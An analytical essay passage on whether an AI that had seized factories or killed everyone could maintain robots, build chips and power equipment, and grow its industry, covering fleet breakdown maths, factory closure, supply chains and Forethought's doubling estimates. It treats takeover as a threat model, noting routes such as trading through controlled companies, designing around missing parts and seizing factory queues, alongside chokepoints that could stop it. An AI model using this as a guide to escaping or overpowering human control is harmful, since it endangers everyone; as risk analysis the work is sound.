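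Chip failures are a smaller problem for an AI than for its developers. A fault in one chip can halt a training run that uses thousands, but copies of a finished model on other chips can keep running. For an AI that had killed everyone, losing power would therefore be a much more urgent problem than losing chips.

### How quickly a fleet shrinks

Suppose an AI has 1,000 mobile robots, working chargers and a steady power supply, and 1% of the robots still working break down each day. This breakdown rate is hypothetical. With no repairs, 1,000 × 0.99^*t* robots still work after *t* days. The table compares this case with several kinds of repair.

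| Repairs | Working after 30 days | After 90 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 740 | 405 | 26 |
| Parts from broken robots, with breakdowns spread evenly over five parts | 942 | 835 | 482 |
| Parts from broken robots, with half of all breakdowns in one part | 860 | 637 | 160 |
| Two repair workers with plenty of spare parts | 844 | 643 | 415 |
| Five repair workers with plenty of spare parts | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |

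Taking parts from broken robots helps because a robot with a failed motor may still have a working battery, computer, gripper and wheel. If each of these five parts causes a fifth of the breakdowns, the stock of each part shrinks by only 0.2% a day, and the AI would have 482 robots left after a year instead of 26. Swapping parts helps less when one part causes most of the breakdowns, because nearly all the broken robots then lack the same part, and it wouldn't help at all if every breakdown were a dead battery.

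The fleet would have about ten breakdowns a day at first, and the AI would also need people or fairly dexterous robots to open the machines, find the faults and fit the replacements. The calculation assumes that these repairs are made immediately and never damage anything.

The last two rows assume that each worker repairs two robots a day. Five workers can repair all ten robots that break down each day, which keeps the fleet at full strength. Two workers can repair only four a day, so the fleet shrinks to 400, the size at which four robots break down each day. A handful of people could therefore make more difference than hundreds of extra robots. If an AI doubled its fleet to 2,000 but had nobody to repair it, only about 51 robots would still be working after a year.

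The result also depends heavily on the breakdown rate. If 0.1% of the working robots broke down each day, 694 of the 1,000 would still work after a year without repairs. With the weekly breakdowns that Cotra and Lee discuss, about a seventh of the working robots would fail each day, and about ten would be left after a month.

Breakdowns would come at irregular intervals. A new fleet may have few failures for a year and then many at once, because its batteries or gearboxes are the same age. A software fault or the loss of a charging depot could stop every robot on the same day. Spare parts would eventually run out unless the AI could make more.

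### Yamakawa's 21 technologies

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, has tried to list everything an AI would need to keep itself going in the physical world. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, names 21 technologies in five groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining and copying hardware | 7 | Finding faults, self-repair, spare parts, self-replication |
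| Managing resources | 3 | Energy supply, raw materials |
| Recognition and sensing | 2 | Touch, vision, identifying objects |
| Learning and adaptation | 4 | Reinforcement learning, applying old skills to new problems |
| Communication and cooperation | 5 | Networks, messages between AIs, ethical judgement |

Yamakawa drew up the list with help from ChatGPT, then asked versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, from level 1 (a few months to several years) to level 5 (possibly more than a century). The chatbots rated each technology four times: with people helping on site, with people helping remotely, with no people on Earth, and with no people in space.

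In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human help decreased, and space was the hardest setting. In two of those runs, the estimates for an AI on Earth without people were a century or more for many of the technologies. In the other two, they were several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethics. Yamakawa concludes that full independence would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology, but that human help could shorten this considerably.

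The fifth run used Gemini in much the same way as the fourth but reversed the order, rating the technologies easiest for an AI alone in space. Yamakawa offers possible reasons, such as plentiful sunlight and fewer regulations. A simpler explanation is that the chatbots had no reliable basis for their answers. The agreement among the other four runs is little reassurance, since the models probably learned from similar text. Yamakawa warns against trusting the ratings too much, but adds that human forecasts can also lack clear logic.

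The list is more useful than the ratings. An AI trying to survive could do without some of the items, such as judging what is ethical by human standards, and developers already use all four of the learning methods. The hardware items correspond much more closely to the problems that stop real machines, such as undetected faults and missing spare parts. Yamakawa expects AI to speed up research on learning more than research on hardware, which depends on physical experiments. Self-replication, which would include making new hardware, ranked among the hardest technologies in all five runs.

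## Whether captured factories could make robots, chips and power equipment

An AI would eventually have to replace the machines it captured, however well it maintained them. Whether captured factories could supply the replacements depends on their closure, which is the share of their parts, materials and energy that they can produce themselves. A car plant has low closure because it buys steel, chips, tyres and the robots that weld its cars. The world economy has complete closure because there is nobody outside it to buy from, but it relies on billions of human workers.

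### From von Neumann to a factory on the Moon

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to study how a machine could build a copy of itself. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, following instructions on a tape. The machine would pick up parts, throw back the ones it didn't need, and join the rest into a second machine. It would then copy the tape for the new machine and switch it on.

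A machine that builds copies of itself from supplied parts is logically possible, but the task becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. In *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. A captured factory that assembled purchased arms, batteries and computers would do little more than that.

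Their book reports a NASA study from the summer of 1980, in which a team designed a factory to copy itself on the Moon, though nobody has built one. A 100-ton "seed" factory would produce 100 tons a year of the materials it was made of, enough for one copy. If the number of factories doubled every year, there would be 512 by the tenth working year.

The team split closure into matter, energy and information. The factory had to make all its materials and parts, generate enough power in the right form, and control every process. It also had to make enough of each part, fast enough. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that 90% to 96% closure was possible for particular products. The team called the remaining 4% to 10% "vitamin parts", which might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

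A factory with 95% closure can make 95% of its own parts by mass. To copy a 100-ton factory, it would still need five tons of bearings and electronics from elsewhere, and nothing in the other 95 tons would run without them. It would also need replacement bearings for itself as its own wear out.

A stockpile delays the problem, but not for long if the system is growing. Suppose an AI starts with one such factory and 75 tons of vitamin parts. It can make 15 copies, which brings it to 16 factories after four doublings. Reaching 32 factories would take 155 tons, so roughly doubling the stockpile gains only one more doubling.

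Adding a machine that makes bearings creates a need for grinding wheels, hardened steel and the machine's own bearings. *Are self replicating machines feasible* also requires a fully closed factory to make every component of itself and all the tools for making those components. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the list of required parts never ends if making each part requires an average of one or more new parts. If the average, *m*, is less than one, the complete list is 1 ÷ (1 − *m*) times as long as the original. An average of 0.5 doubles the list, while 0.95 makes it 20 times as long.

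The last few percent were also the hardest for raw materials. The team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. All three designs it considered needed 2 to 14 kg for 90% closure. For 100% closure, a factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry needed 2,984 kg, but one that used only 18 elements needed 45 kg. Designers could therefore make closure much easier by avoiding whatever was hard to make.

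The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle. It noted that people and machines together already achieve it on Earth, but that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown. It still seems to be unknown. The minimum may be larger than the U.S. economy, whose manufacturers rely on imports even with all their workers in place. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Made in America* (2024), domestic content made up 80% of the value of their output in 2022.

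### What goes into a robot

An industrial arm usually has six powered joints, and a humanoid may have 20 to 40. Most joints need a motor and a gearbox, which turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement with almost no looseness.

| Part | Mostly automated | Mostly needs people | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearboxes | Cutting and grinding the gears | Setting up grinders, matching parts, some assembly | A few Japanese firms, with growing Chinese competition |
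| Motors | Winding coils, inserting magnets | Changing over lines, repairs | Many firms, especially in China, Japan and Germany |
| Magnets | Pressing, heating and cutting | Mining, loading furnaces, inspection | China, with more than 90% of the strongest type |
| Batteries | Coating, stacking and filling cells | Starting up lines, clearing faults | China, with about three-quarters of cells, then South Korea and Japan |
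| Sensors | Making the chips inside them | Calibration, servicing equipment | Japan and South Korea lead in camera chips |
| Finished robots | Moving and fastening heavy parts | Routing cables, finding faults, final tests | Dozens of firms, many of them Chinese |

Nabtesco, a Japanese company, says it makes about 60% of the gearboxes for the larger joints of industrial robots. The grinding machines that gearbox makers use come mainly from Japan, Germany and Switzerland, and contain high-precision bearings and controllers from other suppliers.

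Robot makers can normally get most of these parts within weeks or months, but one government can delay them by restricting exports. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Reviews could take 45 working days, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had paused production lines. The rest of the supply chain for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, was working normally, but Elon Musk said the restrictions were affecting it too.

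Robot factories are becoming more automated at the assembly stage. In March 2025 Figure announced a plant that could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and said its robots would help assemble other robots and carry parts between lines. A month earlier, the manufacturer Jabil had agreed to build humanoids for the robot company Apptronik and test them in its own factories, at first on jobs such as sorting and delivering parts. Both were plans, and both concerned the last step of production, not the making of components such as gearboxes.

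Battery production is probably closer to running without people, because cell lines are already highly automated and CATL's humanoids now plug in connectors on finished packs. But even a battery plant with no staff would need deliveries of lithium compounds, graphite and foil.

### From quartz to a packaged chip

Chipmaking begins with very pure silicon, which manufacturers melt in quartz crucibles because ordinary containers would contaminate it. Much of the best quartz comes from two companies' mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A hurricane closed the mines in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks, and stocks further down the supply chain kept chip plants running.

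| Step | Mostly automated | Mostly needs people | Main suppliers | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Growing crystals, slicing, polishing | Mining quartz, preparing furnaces | Five firms from Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea | Weeks to months |
| Lithography machines | Printing patterns once installed | Building, installing and repairing the machines | One Dutch firm, ASML, for the most advanced | A year or more |
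| Chemicals | Mixing, purifying, piping | Quality checks, transport, plant repairs | Mainly Japan for the light-sensitive coatings | Weeks |
| Making the circuits | Moving wafers and processing them | Repairs, adjusting processes | Mainly TSMC in Taiwan for AI chips | Three months or more |
| Packaging | Placing and bonding chips | Handling faults, servicing tools | Mainly TSMC, with memory from South Korea and the United States | Weeks, plus any queue |

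Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps. Carriers on overhead rails move wafers between machines, and people rarely touch the wafers. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee guesses that most routine tasks in chip plants are already automated. He thinks the plants still employ people largely because machines sometimes need fixing, including at night.

Robots are starting to do some of that repair work. In December 2024 the equipment maker Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robot arm on a cart that services chipmaking machines. It can tighten bolts precisely and clean off residue, and several advanced plants were already using it. A technician still wheels it into place and supervises it. In October 2025 Samsung announced that it would use more than 50,000 Nvidia processors to bring AI into every stage of its chip production. Tacit knowledge would be a much smaller problem for an AI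 that already ran a plant's processes than for an outsider, but the AI would still need robots or people to do the physical work.

Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that chip plants and their equipment suppliers will race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, and she doubts that regulation or habit would delay this by more than a couple of years. That is plausible for chip plants, where companies badly want more output, but less so for the upstream suppliers that Clara Collier raised in the debate. For example, Ajinomoto, a Japanese company better known for seasonings, makes nearly all the insulating film in advanced chip packages.

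ASML's chipmaking machines depend on a long supply chain. Each of its extreme-ultraviolet machines has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from Zeiss and a laser from Trumpf, both German firms. Skilled workers assemble it over several months, take it apart for shipping and rebuild it at the customer's plant. ASML sold only about 50 in 2025. An AI in control of every chip plant in Taiwan could keep using the machines already there, at least while spare parts lasted, but it could not make another.

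A new chip plant also takes years to build and bring into production. TSMC began building its first advanced plant in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, even with money, government backing and experienced staff from Taiwan.

### Transformers, turbines and switchgear

Robots and chip plants need electricity, and electrical equipment has some of the longest waiting times in industry. The waits below are rough 2025 figures for the United States.

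| Equipment | Mostly automated | Mostly needs people | Main suppliers | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Cutting the core steel | Winding coils, stacking cores, connecting, testing | Dozens of firms in Asia, Europe and the Americas | Two to three years |
| Large gas turbines | Machining and coating parts | Casting blades, assembly, balancing | Three firms dominate, from the United States, Germany and Japan | Often four years or more |
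| High-voltage switchgear | Machining, some assembly | Final assembly, testing, installation | A few large European, American and Asian groups | One to three years |

A large transformer can weigh several hundred tons and is often designed for one particular site. Workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, stack thin sheets of special steel into a core, dry the assembly for days and fill the tank with oil. The United States imports about 80% of its large transformers and has only one producer of the core steel.

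The steps in making power equipment that need people are mostly skilled handwork on heavy or awkward objects, which existing robots do badly. These steps are also harder to automate profitably than chipmaking, because a plant may make only a few units of each design.

Production is faster than the waiting times suggest, however. Most of a three-year wait for a transformer is spent in a queue, and building one takes months. An AI that had seized a transformer factory could put its own order first, or take a suitable half-finished unit. It would still need copper, steel, insulating paper and porcelain or polymer insulators.

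An AI could avoid turbines by using solar panels and batteries. Solar factories are highly automated and make a standardized product. But China carries out more than 80% of each main step in making solar panels, and a large solar site still needs switchgear, transformers and power electronics. Robots could install such equipment long before they could make it. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) predicts the same sequence in space, with robots setting up solar arrays and imported reactors well before they can manufacture the active components.

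### How Forethought reached a one-year doubling

Forethought uses two calculations to estimate how fast robots could multiply if these supply chains ran without human labour. Both assume today's physical technology, but with cheap, abundant AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

The first compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new equipment a year, it can replace itself in a year:

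**doubling time ≈ value of physical capital ÷ value added per year**

Value added is the value of a factory's output minus what it spends on materials, parts and services. For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital. Both figures should be in trillions, but the error doesn't affect the ratio between them. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025) puts value added at $2,684.5 billion, and official data republished in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* put manufacturers' fixed assets at $5,464.2 billion. Dividing fixed assets by value added gives 2.04 years. Forethought's summary table prints this ratio upside down, but its worked figures use it correctly.

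The second calculation is of how soon a humanoid would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought supposes that a robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

| | Output over capital | Humanoid payback |
|---|---|---|
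| Before corrections | About 2 years | About 5 months |
| Reasons it could take longer | Complex factories often take over a year to build, and the ratio ignores human labour costs | New robots would need new factories, and building them quickly costs more |
| Reasons it could take less time | Factories could run day and night, and better management might save a factor of 2 to 4 | AI could replace human planning and design, perhaps half the cost of a robot |
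| After corrections | About 1 year or less | About 1 year or less |

The largest correction in the second method is for new factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the factory will make robots for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double in one year, a new factory would have to pay for itself in that year, and this part of the robot's cost would be ten times as high. Forethought thinks that this problem and the extra cost of building in a hurry would largely disappear at a doubling time of two years. The correction therefore raises the estimated doubling time from five months to one or two years, and cheaper planning and design bring it back to about one year.

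*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation, in which a robot earns a 200% annual return and repays its cost in under six months. It adds that growth would at first depend on how quickly anyone could build robots, which a financial return doesn't measure.

Forethought trusts its first method more. Its main text gives about a year, but a version of its appendix settles on "a few years". Forethought cites as a precedent products in high demand, such as solar panels and smartphones, which have doubled about every two years. Growth has been much slower for robots.

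### The assumptions behind the estimate

The most important assumption is that robots work as well as people. If a robot worked three times as many hours as a person but at a quarter of human speed, its work would be worth $30,000 a year, and a $100,000 robot would take more than three years to repay its cost. A robot that wore out after two years would never repay it. Forethought doesn't claim that present robots work as well as people, so this doesn't undermine the estimate as a forecast of what better robots could do, but the estimate doesn't apply to an AI that captured today's machines.

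The first method also counts all manufacturing as if it could make machines. In the CEIC figures for 2022, chemical, food and petroleum companies held 41% of the sector's fixed assets, while machinery makers held only 6%. A bakery can't produce a lathe, but in a normal economy its owners can sell bread and buy one, and the lathe maker can expand to meet the demand. Over a few years, companies could also retool some of the other plants to make machines.

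The $5.4 trillion also includes software and research, which the official figures count as fixed assets. Including them affects the figures for drug companies most. Leaving them out would shorten the calculated doubling time.

The ratio also leaves out suppliers. Factories buy ore, fuel and electricity from other sectors, and those sectors would have to double too. American mining, including oil and gas, had about $2.0 trillion of fixed assets and $461 billion of value added in 2022, a ratio of 4.3 years. Including mining raises the ratio from 2.0 years for manufacturing alone to 2.4 years. Adding power stations, railways and ports would probably raise it further.

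These corrections are modest, and superhuman management might outweigh them all. Forethought's estimate is a reasonable guess for a whole economy with very good robots, but it gives almost no information about a few hundred factories that an AI has seized and that nobody will trade with.

### Growth in factories cut off from trade

An isolated group of factories can't sell what it has in surplus to buy what it lacks. Suppose an AI controls plants that can make the frames, motors and batteries for 10,000 humanoids a month. It has no gearbox factory, but it finds 60,000 gearboxes in a warehouse. If each humanoid needs 30, the AI can build 2,000 robots, and production will stop after about six days. By Forethought's ratio, these factories might still look able to double in a year or two, because they have most of the required capital.

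Seizing more factories would help an AI only if they made things its existing factories couldn't. An AI that captured all Chinese industry would have magnets, batteries, solar panels, transformers and most of the robot parts it needed, but no supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. One that captured all American industry would have turbines and some advanced chip plants, but would be short of magnets and transformers. Both captures would be far larger than any takeover of robot fleets, yet in either case the AI would still need millions of workers unless robots had replaced them.

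The best reply is that an AI could design around the parts and materials it lacked, as in the design for the 18-element lunar factory. If it accepted worse robots and slower computers, it could need considerably fewer vitamin parts, the ones it has to get from outside. Motors can work without rare-earth magnets if they are allowed to be larger or less efficient. Simpler gearboxes are heavier and looser, but many more workshops can make them. Chip plants can use older lithography machines, which Nikon and Canon also make, to produce chips that use more electricity for the same work.

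The AI would have to test the new designs and retool factories to make them, and a worse robot needs more repairs and does less work. Nobody has shown how small or simple a closed industry could be and still make its own machine tools. Very capable AI might design a much smaller one than human engineers have, but this is a guess because nobody has done the engineering.

### What stockpiles and continued trade would change

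Some vitamin parts (those the factories can't make themselves) are easy to store. A few lorries could carry the processors for a million robots, and magnets and bearings keep for years. AI chips also last for years, so an AI that stopped growing could postpone making new ones. But many of the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking last only six months to a year, even in cold storage, so a chip plant can't rely on a ten-year stock of them.

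A stockpile is therefore much more useful for survival than for growth. If a fleet uses 1,000 spare gearboxes a year, 10,000 will last ten years, but if the fleet and its gearbox use double every year, they will run out during the fourth year.

Continued trade would help far more, but only if suppliers could keep up. Suppose an AI has 100 factories, each able to make everything for a copy of itself in a year except the vitamin parts, and outside suppliers provide enough of those for 100 new factories a year. The AI would have 200 factories after one year and 1,100 after ten. With unlimited vitamin parts, it would have 102,400 after ten years. A fixed supply makes growth linear instead of exponential, however good the AI's own factories are.

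In a normal market, suppliers would expand as orders grew. An AI that kept trading through companies it controlled could benefit from this, and might eventually approach Forethought's rate if robots became good enough. It would not need closure in the meantime. But its orders for gearboxes, transformers and lithography parts would have to grow every year, and they would go to a small number of firms that know their customers well. Any of those firms could halt the expansion by refusing to deliver, and so could the government that issues a firm's export licences by denying them.
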